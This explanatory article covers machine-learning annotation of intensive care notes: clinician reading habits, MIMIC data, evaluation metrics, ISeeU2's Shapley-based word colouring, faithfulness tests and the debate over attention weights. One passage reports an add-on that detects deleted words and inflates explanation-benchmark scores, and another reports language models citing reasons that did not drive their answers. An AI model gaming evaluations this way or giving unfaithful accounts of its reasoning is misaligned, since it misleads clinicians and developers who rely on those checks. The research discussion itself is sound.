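# Machine-learning annotation of medical notes for intensive care staff: uses, risks and validation

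## Notes in intensive care and what it means to annotate them

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats hospital patients who need constant monitoring and, often, machines that take over the work of the lungs or kidneys. The staff document this treatment in an electronic health record. Much of the record is numbers, but a large part is free-text notes in which nurses, physicians and other specialists describe the patient's state, what they did and what they plan to do. In machine-learning annotation, software trained on past records adds something to these notes without changing the original text. The addition is most often a mark (or highlight) that draws the reader's attention to a passage, but it can also be a label or a link.

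Researchers proposed annotation tools because ICUs produce more text than their staff can read closely. They tend to promise that the tools will pick out "important" or "relevant" passages, but the software selects passages on quite different grounds. For example, a sentence that helps a computer predict death may be of no use to the doctor reading it.

### Who writes the notes and when staff read them

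Nurses write notes throughout the shift about the patient's condition, the treatments they gave and their conversations with the family. Physicians write an admission note when the patient arrives and a progress note each day after that. In teaching hospitals, a resident (a qualified doctor in specialist training) usually writes a long note, and the attending physician, who has final responsibility, adds a shorter one. Radiologists report on each scan, and respiratory therapists write about the ventilator and the patient's breathing. Dietitians, social workers and consultants from other departments contribute less regularly.

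Wright, Dunbar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Designing Information Display to Support Critical Care*, fitted 20 ICU clinicians with eye-trackers for an hour of ordinary work, then played back the recordings and asked what they had been looking for. With a new patient, clinicians wanted the full background, including past illnesses, home medications and the reason for the ICU stay. With a patient they already knew, at handover or before rounds, they wanted whatever had changed since they last looked. They also looked for single items, such as a laboratory result due that afternoon, and skimmed across several patients to decide whom to see first. The same sentence can therefore be essential in one situation and clutter in another, as when a doctor needs a patient's history of lung disease on Monday but already knows it by Wednesday.

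ICU clinicians do their heaviest reading early in the morning. Zhang, Mosier and Subbian (2025), in *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?*, followed nine care teams in two ICUs of one US hospital system. Residents and fellows (physicians in subspecialty training) started reviewing the record between 5:30 and 6:00. At about 8:00 the team began rounds, going from room to room while the residents presented each patient. Most of the clinicians opened the notes first. They complained that repetitive notes buried the facts they needed, and they checked the record's overnight ventilator data with the bedside nurses.

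Physicians in intensive care have little time for each patient. *Analysing EHR navigation patterns and digital workflows among physicians during ICU pre-rounds* (Coleman, Gotz and colleagues, 2020) describes six trainees reviewing the electronic records of 52 patients they already knew. The average review took 3 minutes 5 seconds and involved 6.3 screens.

### How much there is to read

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, measured 60,127 progress notes written between 2017 and 2022 in one medical ICU in Portland, Oregon. The median resident note was 10,690 characters long, about three and a half single-spaced pages, compared with 1,922 characters for attendings. For a trainee with nine patients, the previous day's resident notes alone would be about thirty pages to read in the morning.

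Most patients also have notes from earlier care. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted these notes at a Wisconsin health system in *Call me Dr Ishmael*. Patients who went from the emergency department to intensive or intermediate care in 2022 had a median of 424 earlier notes, or 75,654 words, which would take about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. In 2010 the median was 20,992 words. A quarter of the 2022 patients had fewer than 8,000 words on file, and another quarter had more words than *Moby Dick*. These counts leave out radiology and laboratory reports and everything from other hospitals.

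For the numerical data, papers on ICU information overload often cite a figure of more than 1,300 data points per patient per day, as Coleman and colleagues do. The figure comes from a 2008 study by Manor-Shulman, Beyene, Frndova and colleagues, who counted 1,165 documented items per patient-day in 2000 and 1,471 in 2005. It deserves some caution because the study took place in a children's ICU at a university-affiliated hospital, as Pierson noted in *Volume of Clinical Information Generated in the ICU* (2009), and adult units today may well document more. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) reports that ICU nurses made 633 to 689 manual entries per 12-hour shift in flowsheets (the charts that hold vital signs and nursing assessments), or nearly one a minute.

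Notes are difficult to use not only because they are long but also because much of their text is old. In the Portland ICU, residents had copied half of their text from elsewhere in the record and typed or dictated only 16% of it; the rest came from templates. Grattan and colleagues had one reviewer check the copied text in 173 resident notes against orders, medication records and scan reports. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions of something that the staff had done or ordered. In other cases, the note contradicted the record or was out of date. One note still described an improvement and a plan to stop dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, after the patient had worsened and the team had restarted the drug. Annotation software that marked this plan would be directing staff to a relevant but false sentence.

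### What clinicians read and what they skip

The best-known study of which parts of a note physicians read was done outside the ICU. *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?* (Brown, Marquard and colleagues, 2014) tracked the eyes of ten hospitalists, physicians who care for patients on general wards, as each read three notes. They spent most of their time on the "Impression and Plan" section and read it slowly. They read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results quickly, even where those sections were longer. In the simulated verbal handoffs they gave afterwards, only 9% of the content came from outside "Impression and Plan".

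The skipped sections still matter, but ICU physicians look up vital signs and laboratory values on other screens, where they are more current. In the pre-round reviews that Coleman and colleagues observed, the screen with test results drew 17.9% of visits, the screen with notes from the current stay 8.2%, and the tab with older notes 9.1%. A glance counts the same as a long read in these figures. Nearly a third of the reviews, however, began with the current notes. Notes make up a much larger share of the reading when the patient is new.

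In the questionnaires behind *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission*, physicians recalled using a median of 11 pieces of information per ICU admission, and only four items came up in more than half of the cases. This is not a strong argument for filtering the record down to a dozen facts, because 51 different items were useful to at least one physician, and a physician who remembers using 11 may have needed to read many more to find them.

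The use of notes also differs by profession. *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making* reports interviews in a children's ICU, which found that physicians opened medical progress notes two or three times a shift and nurses once at most, while both groups opened consultants' notes more than three times. On general wards, nurses and therapists told Payne, Keller and colleagues (*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, 2021) that they valued detailed physician notes, wanted more about discharge plans, and would be happy to do without the laboratory and radiology sections. Physicians and other prescribing staff read notes more often when the author signed them before noon, but nurses' reading did not depend on the time of signing.

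ICU clinicians told Wright and colleagues that colouring abnormal laboratory values conveys information, but that critically ill patients have so many abnormal values for so long that the colour no longer directs their attention. Highlighting in notes could fail in the same way if software marks a lot of text.

Larger studies are under way. *Investigation of Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, 2025) describes eye-tracking sessions in which 81 ICU clinicians at four US centres reviewed simulated patients and then answered scored questions about them. *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records* (Khairat, Morelli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a follow-on randomised trial comparing ordinary records with a dashboard that groups data by organ system. Both studies could link reading behaviour to correct answers,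 which the older studies mostly could not, but neither tests marks inside notes.

### The MIMIC records

Most research on annotating ICU notes uses one family of databases, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care (MIMIC). It holds records from the ICUs of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers anywhere can use it after training in data protection and signing an agreement. The third version, MIMIC-III, covers 2001 to 2012. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, who used it to build a model that predicts death from nursing notes, counted the notes of 21,415 patients with ICU stays longer than 48 hours:

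| Note type | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing/other | 83,147 | 36.8% |
| Radiology | 61,096 | 27.0% |
| Nursing | 43,790 | 19.4% |
| Physician | 27,789 | 12.3% |
| Respiratory | 5,728 | 2.5% |
| All others | 4,532 | 2.0% |

Many patients lacked several of these types, and about a fifth had no nursing note. Where nursing text existed, it averaged 1,253 words per patient. It is also hard for outsiders to read. For example, "denies cp sob" means the patient reports no chest pain or shortness of breath.

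The limits of MIMIC carry over to nearly everything built on it. Its notes come from one hospital, and a model can learn that hospital's abbreviations, templates and division of labour as easily as it learns medicine. To protect privacy, the curators replaced names and dates in the text with placeholders and shifted the ages of patients over 89, who appear in the data to be about 300 years old. Live records contain the real names, dates and ages. The notes are also old, and predate the growth in copied text that Grattan and colleagues measured. The successor, MIMIC-IV, has more recent patients, but its collection of notes launched with only discharge summaries and radiology reports. Discharge summaries are written at the end of a stay, so they don't help in studying what a nurse should read on the second night.

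### Four products and one source of confusion

Papers use "annotation" and "highlighting" loosely, and four different products go by these names or get evaluated alongside them.

- **Marks inside a note.** The software colours or underlines words or sentences. The reader still has the full text, so a bad mark costs attention but removes nothing.
- **Labels for extracted findings.** The software detects that a radiology report mentions, say, pneumonia, and attaches a tag that staff can search or count. *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* is an example from outside the ICU, with 138,250 notes from Mount Sinai Hospital. A label is usually right or wrong in a way that a third party can check. Whether anyone needed it is another matter.
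- **Generated summaries with links.** A language model writes new text and links its statements to the passages they came from. Only the links annotate the notes. The summary itself stands in for them, and a reader who stops there never sees what it left out.
- **Rankings of patients by urgency.** The software may take notes as its input, but what the staff see is an ordered list. Nothing in any note changes.

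In hand annotation, by contrast, researchers pay people, often clinicians or medical students, to label old notes for training or testing a model. Researchers then score the software against these human judgements, called reference labels. In computer science, an "annotated" set of notes is nearly always one labelled this way, and the nurses and doctors on the unit never see the labels. High agreement with the reference labels means that the software labels notes much as the people who labelled them did, under the instructions they were given.

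### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a progress note has 40 sentences, and 8 are relevant according to the reference labels, meaning that a clinician needs them for a stated task such as presenting the patient on rounds. The software marks 10 sentences, including 5 of the 8 relevant ones. Precision is the share of marked sentences that are relevant, here 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of relevant sentences that the software marked, here 5 out of 8, or 0.63.

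Ten marks placed at random would hit two of the 8 relevant sentences on average. This software hit five, so it has clearly learned something, but it missed three. Marking all 40 sentences would raise recall to 1.0 but lower precision to 0.20, so neither number means much alone. Both measures weight every sentence equally, although the three misses might be trivial, or one might report bleeding that started overnight. Both also depend on who chose the 8 relevant sentences. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) defines relevance by the combination of user, clinical task and patient, so a nurse at handover could have a different 8.

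AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), by contrast, usually describes how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. If two patients died and three survived, there are six pairs of one who died and one who survived. If in five of those pairs the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

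A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's model has an AUROC of 0.86, and at its standard threshold it flags 72% of the patients who die and 17% of those who survive. About 10% of their patients died, so in a group of 1,000 it would flag roughly 70 who die and 153 who survive, and fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. The more important limitation for annotation is that an AUROC for predicting death doesn't measure whether the words the model marked were worth reading, because it is calculated only from the predicted risks and whether each patient died.

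### Three questions to ask of any mark

Marking a sentence in a note can mean that it predicts an outcome, that a clinician needs it, or that drawing attention to it would improve a decision. "Family meeting about comfort care tomorrow" would raise almost any model's estimate of the risk of death, but the team arranged that meeting and learns nothing from the highlight. "Throat swelled after penicillin in 2011" probably changes the estimate little, but whoever prescribes the next antibiotic badly needs to know it. Marking that sentence improves care only if the prescriber would otherwise have missed it, and an allergy warning elsewhere on the screen may already have alerted them. Precision and recall against good reference labels can show that software finds sentences like the one about penicillin. To learn whether marking them changes what anyone prescribes, researchers have to compare clinicians'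 decisions on similar cases with and without the marks.

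## Marks taken from a model that predicts death

One way to choose which words of a note to mark is to train a model that predicts an outcome from the text, then colour the words that moved its prediction. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did this with ISeeU2, a model that uses nursing notes to estimate each patient's risk of dying. Their software colours words red if they raised the estimate and blue if they lowered it. They designed the colours mainly to explain the model's estimates, but in their discussion they also suggested that coloured notes could eventually be easier for ICU staff to handle. That is a different purpose, because the words that moved the estimate may not be the ones staff need to read.

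### How ISeeU2 estimates the risk

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez studied 16,970 patients in MIMIC-III who had stayed in the ICU for more than 48 hours and had at least one nursing note. Of these, 1,659 (9.78%) died. The model uses only what nurses wrote in the first 48 hours. The researchers removed very common words such as "the" and made every patient's text 500 words long. They cut the beginning of longer texts and filled shorter ones with padding, a blank symbol that stands for no word.

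The model is a small convolutional neural network. It turns each word into a list of ten numbers, which it adjusts during training. A layer of 32 pattern detectors then slides along the text, five words at a time, so that a detector can respond to a phrase as well as to a single word. The next layer keeps the strongest response among neighbouring positions, and 50 further units combine these responses into one number between 0 and 1. Because survivors outnumbered deaths by nine to one, the researchers gave more weight in training to errors on patients who died. This discourages the network from predicting survival for everyone, but it also raises the outputs, so an output of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of such patients die.

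The researchers split the patients into five groups, trained the model on four at a time and tested it on the fifth. The average AUROC was 0.863. At a warning threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 72% of the patients who died (its sensitivity) and left 83% of survivors unflagged (its specificity), so about 31% of flagged patients would die. A version limited to the first 24 hours of notes reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.745 for SAPS-II, an established score based on first-day measurements, age and chronic illness.

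ISeeU2 had several forerunners. In *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction*, Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) reached 0.963 for death in hospital, but they gave their model every note from the stay except the discharge summary, and the last notes before a death often make the outcome obvious. They also trained the model to predict death from each sentence alone, which let them rank a patient's sentences. For one patient, the sentences that pointed most strongly to death described tumours that had spread to the brain. Some neutral sentences also ranked too high for either death or survival, because training treats every sentence about a patient who died, even "the remaining support lines are unchanged", as a sentence about dying.

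*ISeeU* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2019) had already predicted death from 22 kinds of patient data, such as heart rate, urine output and age, with an AUROC of 0.874. *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes* combined notes with all available vital signs and laboratory values for 101,196 ICU patients and reached an AUROC of 0.922.

These models used different patients and time windows, so their figures can't be compared directly. The figures also don't measure the quality of the marks, because ISeeU2's AUROC would still be 0.863 if someone shuffled the colours in every note.

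### Shapley values: dividing the risk among the words

The colours in ISeeU2 come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players and the predicted risk is the winnings. Let N be the set of all n words in the note, S any group of words that leaves out word i, and v(S) the risk that the model predicts when it sees only the words in S. The Shapley value of word i is

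$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is the change in risk when word i joins the group S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the words in which exactly the members of S come before word i. The formula therefore gives the average change in risk from adding word i, taken over every possible order of adding the words to an empty note.

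Suppose a note consists of the two words "without melena". Melena is black, tarry stool, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or gut. Suppose also that a model gives these risks:

| Words the model sees | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| "without" | 10% |
| "melena" | 30% |
| "without melena" | 6% |

If "melena" comes first, it raises the risk by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If it comes second, it lowers the risk by 4 points, from 10% to 6%. The average is +8, so the software would colour "melena" red. "Without" changes nothing when it comes first and lowers the risk by 24 points when it comes second. Its average is −12, so the software would colour it blue. The two averages add up to −4, which is the difference in points between the empty note and the full one.

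In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The values must sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A word that is absent must get zero. If a model changes so that a word contributes more, regardless of which other words are present, the word's value must not fall. These conditions govern how credit for a prediction is divided among the words, but Shapley values meet them even if the model's predictions are wrong.

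### DeepLIFT and the smoothing filter

The formula takes far too long to compute for real notes. With 500 positions, each word requires a sum over 2^499 groups of other words, and 2^499 has 151 digits. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez therefore used an approximation called DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

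DeepLIFT runs the network on the real note and on a neutral "reference" input, and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two. It then divides the difference in predicted risk among the units that feed the output, divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back to the words. The shares always add up to the total difference, and the calculation needs only a single backward pass.

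If a network predicts a high risk whenever a note contains "intubated" or "ventilated", deleting just one of those words from a note that contains both doesn't change the prediction. A simpler method that deletes one word at a time would therefore give both words a score of zero. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by comparing the note with a reference that contains neither word and dividing the credit between them.

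The colours depend on the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues call this choice critical. ISeeU2 represents words as lists of numbers and uses the average of these lists as its reference. This amounts to a text made of one average word, which no nurse could write. A blue "afebrile" (without fever) therefore means the word lowered the predicted risk compared with this average word. A nurse would more naturally take it to mean the patient is safer than one with a fever.

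Lundberg and Lee also showed that DeepLIFT gives Shapley values only if the inputs are independent and the network is linear. Words in a nursing note depend heavily on their neighbours, and ISeeU2 is not linear. Shrikumar and colleagues describe one way the approximation can fail. If a high output requires two inputs together, the simpler version of DeepLIFT can give one of them all the credit. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez rightly present the Shapley value as a theoretically sound basis for their marks, but they report no comparison between their approximate values and a slower, more accurate estimate.

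The raw colours changed sharply from word to word, so the researchers smoothed them. Each word's new value is 0.4 times its old value, plus 0.2 times the value of each direct neighbour and 0.1 times the value of each word two places away. A word with a value of 10 among words with a value of 0 drops to 4, and its direct neighbours rise to 2. A word at +5 next to a word at −10, with zeros around them, ends at 0 and loses its colour. The smoothed colours are easier to look at, and the researchers call them more intuitive, but a word's colour may now come from its neighbours. The smoothing also ignores sentence boundaries, so the last word of a sentence about the kidneys can affect the colour of the first word of the next sentence, about the family.

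### What the marks looked like

The published examples, which the researchers picked at random, include one patient who bled from the stomach after a procedure on the coronary arteries. "Melena", a sign of such bleeding, stood out in a word cloud of the terms that counted toward survival. The original phrase was "stable present wo melena stool", where "wo" means "without". The two-word example shows how this can happen. If "melena" alone had raised the risk only from 10% to 12%, its Shapley value would have been −1 and its colour blue. A word's value depends on its context, so a list of words without their sentences is close to useless.

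Other marks made sense at once, such as the one on "guaic pos heme", which records a test that found blood in the stool. Some looked wrong, such as those on "clots", in a sentence about clots that staff had suctioned out, and on "pt", which means "patient". The researchers suggest that these may be statistical flukes.

The model counted the drug clopidogrel, which also appears in the notes under its brand name Plavix, as evidence of survival. That may be statistically sound, since many patients who get it after a heart procedure do well. But clopidogrel also makes bleeding worse, so whether to continue it was an important decision for this patient, and a colour that signals a good prognosis does little to help staff make that decision.

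Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez found that most of the padding, the blank symbols added to short texts, counted as evidence of survival. Patients who died had longer nursing notes, averaging 1,431 words compared with 1,233 for survivors, presumably because nurses write more about sicker patients. The researchers regard the result as a strength because the network had found useful information in the length of the notes. It is a drawback in a reading aid, because part of the reason for a low risk lies in symbols that staff would never see. A nurse who wrote little because the night was busy could also make a patient look safer.

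The 500-word limit causes the opposite problem, because the software cannot mark words that the network never received. The median patient had 952 words of nursing notes. Even if a third were common words that the software removed anyway, the limit would have cut more than 100 of the rest from the beginning. If the notes were in chronological order, the lost text came from the start of the stay, when nurses often record why the patient came in. On a screen, the lost words would look the same as words that the network had processed and rated unimportant.

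Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez judged the marks by looking at examples. They did not ask clinicians to use or rate them, and they had no separate test set, only the five-way split of patients from one hospital. Their 2022 journal version reports the same AUROC. The study does not establish whether the marks are any good or, separately, how such a model would do at other hospitals.

### Faithful, plausible and relevant

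When the researchers called "guaic pos heme" intuitive and "pt" incorrect, they were judging whether the marks were plausible, meaning reasonable to someone who knows medicine. A mark is faithful if it correctly shows what drove the model's output. The mark on "pt" might be faithful, since the network may have picked up a chance pattern around that word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confuse these two properties, and argued that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model reached its output, and so can only judge whether the explanation sounds right.

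For the same reason, they advise against testing faithfulness with reference labels. Labels record what people think should matter, and a faithful explanation of a bad prediction should differ from them. Because any explanation simplifies the model, they expect that no method will be perfectly faithful. They ask instead for measures of how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or type of input.

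A mark can be faithful to the model's reasoning and look reasonable, yet be irrelevant to a clinician's task. If a nurse wants to know what changed overnight, such a mark on a diagnosis from last week doesn't help. A mark that has nothing to do with the model's reasoning could still highlight the one sentence the nurse needs. So a unit that only wants help with reading has no particular reason to care whether marks are faithful to a model that predicts death. It needs relevant marks, and training software on what clinicians look for is a more direct way to get them. Faithfulness becomes important when staff also see the predicted risk and use the marks to decide how far to trust it.

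### Testing faithfulness by deleting words

If marks are faithful, removing the marked words should change the prediction, and the marked words alone should be enough to produce it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, turned these two ideas into measures. Let x be the full text, r the marked words, and m the probability that the model gives to the outcome it originally predicted:

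$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Here x∖r is the text without the marked words. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.80 from a full note, 0.35 without the marked words, and 0.74 from the marked words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06. Faithful marks should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Both scores need to be compared with those for random marks. If deleting the same number of random words lowers the risk only to 0.78, the marks are clearly better than chance.

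These tests require no human opinion about the marks, but they can mislead. ICU notes are repetitive, so deleting one mention of "intubated" may change nothing even when the model relies on the word, because four other mentions remain. A text with words deleted also differs from the training data, and this alone may change the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states the formal condition that a deletion test is valid only if training prepared the model for such altered texts.

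ISeeU2 would break this condition. Deleting 50 words from a short note adds 50 padding symbols, and most padding counts as evidence of survival. The predicted risk would therefore tend to fall whichever words were deleted, so even random marks might seem comprehensive. In a long note, the deletion would instead bring in 50 earlier words that the software had cut.

Developers can also inflate the scores on purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an add-on that detects whether words have been removed from a text and changes the model's output if they have. The paper reports that, on ERASER's medical dataset, the add-on raised the comprehensiveness of random marks from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on complete texts. A good score from a developer who is selling the model is therefore weak evidence unless someone else has examined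 the model. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez ran neither deletion test, so only the theory behind DeepLIFT supports the faithfulness of their marks.

### The dispute over attention weights

Before and after ISeeU2, many researchers took their marks from attention. An attention layer gives each word a weight, and words with larger weights contribute more to the next step of the calculation. The weights add up to 1 and are available with every prediction without extra computation, so they look like ready-made highlights. A typical example is *ClinicalBERT* (2019), which presents a model that predicts readmission to hospital from notes. The paper illustrates the model's predictions with a sentence about heart failure in which "acute" and "chronic" have high weights, but the picture shows only one of the network's 144 attention mechanisms.

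Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, criticized this practice. They found that attention weights often had little to do with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on MIMIC-III. For predicting death within a year, adding attention to a recurrent network (one that processes the words in sequence) raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.83. But the weights correlated only modestly (about 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1) with the gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each word. In one note, moving the weights to quite different words changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. If two different sets of highlights go with the same prediction, it is hard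 to say that either set is the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to include the rest of the model. They trained models to produce alternative weights and found that these did badly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the original weights carried real information. The clinical results are compatible with this view. In a much simpler network, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between attention and gradients for the same prediction of death, so how far one can trust attention depends partly on the rest of the network.

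ERASER shows most clearly why attention was so appealing, which is that its marks can agree well with people's. It also shows that marks that agree better with people's can be a worse guide to what the model's output depends on. On its medical dataset, which consists of articles about clinical trials, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention matched the passages marked by people far better than gradients did (0.506 compared with 0.016). Yet the comprehensiveness of the attention marks was −0.002, about the same as for random words. The model was not good at this task, which weakens the result, but a milder version of the gap appeared on film reviews, where the model did very well. There, attention matched people's marks better than LIME, a method that tests many altered versions of the text (0.417 compared with 0.280), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.129 compared with 0.187).

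Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance. In experiments with people, they still found it unsuitable for building trust and reliance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon. Someone choosing software for an ICU hardly needs it settled, because both camps agree that attention weights need testing in the model at hand. A supplier who offers the weights as an explanation should be able to show the results of that testing.

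### Recent evidence on clinical text

Newer work has mostly moved from attention to attributions, such as those of DeepLIFT, and to explanations written by a language model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Fayyaz and colleagues in which attributions were more faithful than the explanations language models gave when asked, and agreed better with human marks.

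Human marks are a poor guide to which text makes a model accurate. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) tested this on clinical reports from which a model had to identify where a cancer started. People had marked the passages that justified each answer, about 4% of the text on average. Models trained on full reports did best, followed by models trained on everything except the marked passages, then models trained only on those passages. The marked passages did matter for the rarer cancers. But a model can evidently get much of its accuracy from text that experts wouldn't mark, so marks that faithfully show what the model used may look strange to a doctor even when the prediction is right.

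Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the written reasons six language models gave for their answers to 150 medical exam questions. They asked each model for its answer and the clinical concepts behind it, then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. Pairs of models that usually agreed on the answer cited few of the same concepts.

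The headline figure probably exaggerates the problem. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could rely on one clue and still answer correctly without it, as with the repeated "intubated". That would also explain why correct answers scored lower. Incorrect answers are often unstable, and some may have changed on the second attempt by chance. Bolla and colleagues found that answers that varied more between repeated runs also scored higher on their measure. In their worked example, two concepts counted as real causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, don't appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent list of clinical reasons as a record of how the model got its answer.

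*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, a positive correlation between how plausible a model's explanations were and how faithful they were. If that held generally, clinicians could judge an explanation's faithfulness partly by how sensible it sounds. But the study tested only a small sample of models, used another language model to judge plausibility, and used no medical texts.

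None of these experiments used ICU notes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers test clinical reasoning. It found at least one direct test of faithfulness in medicine, based on multiple-choice answers, but none that covers long free-text records as part of a wider assessment.

### Two hard cases

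In a well-known case that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez retell in *ISeeU*, a neural network learned to predict death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. More of these patients survived because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, not because asthma protected them. The network outperformed the alternatives, but the researchers dropped it in favour of models they could understand.

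Suppose a similar model coloured "history of asthma" blue in a note. The mark would be faithful, because asthma did lower the predicted risk, but most doctors would find it implausible. The passage would be highly relevant, since asthma affects how staff should treat the patient, but the colour would be misleading. A nurse who took blue to mean "less to worry about" might watch the patient less closely, which would remove the extra care that had made the low prediction accurate. Better attribution methods would not help, because the fault is in what the model learned.

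The phrase "comfort measures only" means that staff have stopped trying to prolong the patient's life and now treat only pain and distress. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* covers 136,236 admissions in the United States. Staff had recorded this decision within 24 hours for 0.6% of them, and 74.1% of those patients died in hospital, compared with 6.5% of patients with no limits on treatment. Any competent model would give the phrase a large weight, and a mark on it would be both faithful and plausible. The problem is that the team already knows about the decision, as it would about a planned family meeting on comfort care.

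A doctor covering an unfamiliar unit at night needs to know about the phrase before starting resuscitation. It changes what to do in an emergency, and would be just as relevant to that doctor if it predicted nothing. A clear field at the top of the record would work better than a red phrase on the third page.

Removing this one phrase from the training data would not solve the problem. In the same admissions, patients with any recorded limit on treatment, including an instruction not to resuscitate, accounted for about a third of all deaths. *Natural language word embeddings as a glimpse into healthcare language* found that clinicians describe these decisions in many different ways, some of which only imply a poor prognosis, and that such language is associated with death. A model trained on notes will therefore learn partly from the team's own judgement, and its marks will show staff judgements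 they have already recorded.

Much of the rest may repeat what staff can see on the monitors. *From Sentiment to Signal* reviews research on the emotional tone of nursing notes. Tone predicts death, but in the largest group of patients, adding it to a model based on a severity score raised the AUROC only from 0.809 to 0.819. ISeeU2 uses far more of the text than its tone, and it outperformed SAPS-II. But Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not combine the two, so it is unclear how much of what the marks point to would be new to someone who already knows the patient's measurements.

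### Do explanations help staff catch errors?

The argument for showing explanations to clinicians is that they help them judge whether to trust a prediction. A doctor who sees only a low risk might accept it, but one who also sees "asthma" in blue can recognise the mistake and ignore the number. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez write that users can compare the marks with clinical expectations and so "be certain" that the reasons behind predictions are sound. Their study supports the weaker claim that explanations can help reveal faults, since without Shapley values they would probably not have noticed that padding affected the predictions.

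However, they found it by examining the values of padding across many texts, with time to think and full access to the model. A nurse with one note on the screen has none of these advantages, and would see neither the padding nor the words that the software had cut. The trainees whom Coleman and colleagues timed spent about three minutes on each patient, which leaves little time to question a model's explanations. Explanations are much easier to justify as a tool for developers, who can fix what they find before anyone uses the software.

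Critics also fear that marks can make a bad prediction more convincing. A red mark on "metastatic" looks sensible whether or not the predicted risk of death is right. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because it gives people a reason to trust the output that is unrelated to how the model produced it. They cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too much. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects on moral grounds that developers who pursue plausibility for its own sake are trying to persuade people regardless of whether the model is correct.

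Clinicians can catch errors this way only if odd marks are more common on wrong predictions than on right ones. If "pt" and "clots" are marked just as often when the model is right, staff will either reject many good predictions or learn to ignore odd marks, including the blue on "asthma". Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not compare the two groups, although they had the data to do so.

Even a positive result would not prove that the marks were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, even though every explanation would be false. A hospital might reasonably want such a system to warn staff about wrong answers, but it would be a terrible guide to which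 parts of a note to read.

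## Marks that show what clinicians look for, and whether they help

Researchers can also record which information clinicians want for a particular task, then train a model to mark the same kind of information for new patients. Unlike ISeeU2, which predicts who will die, such a model predicts what a reader will look for.

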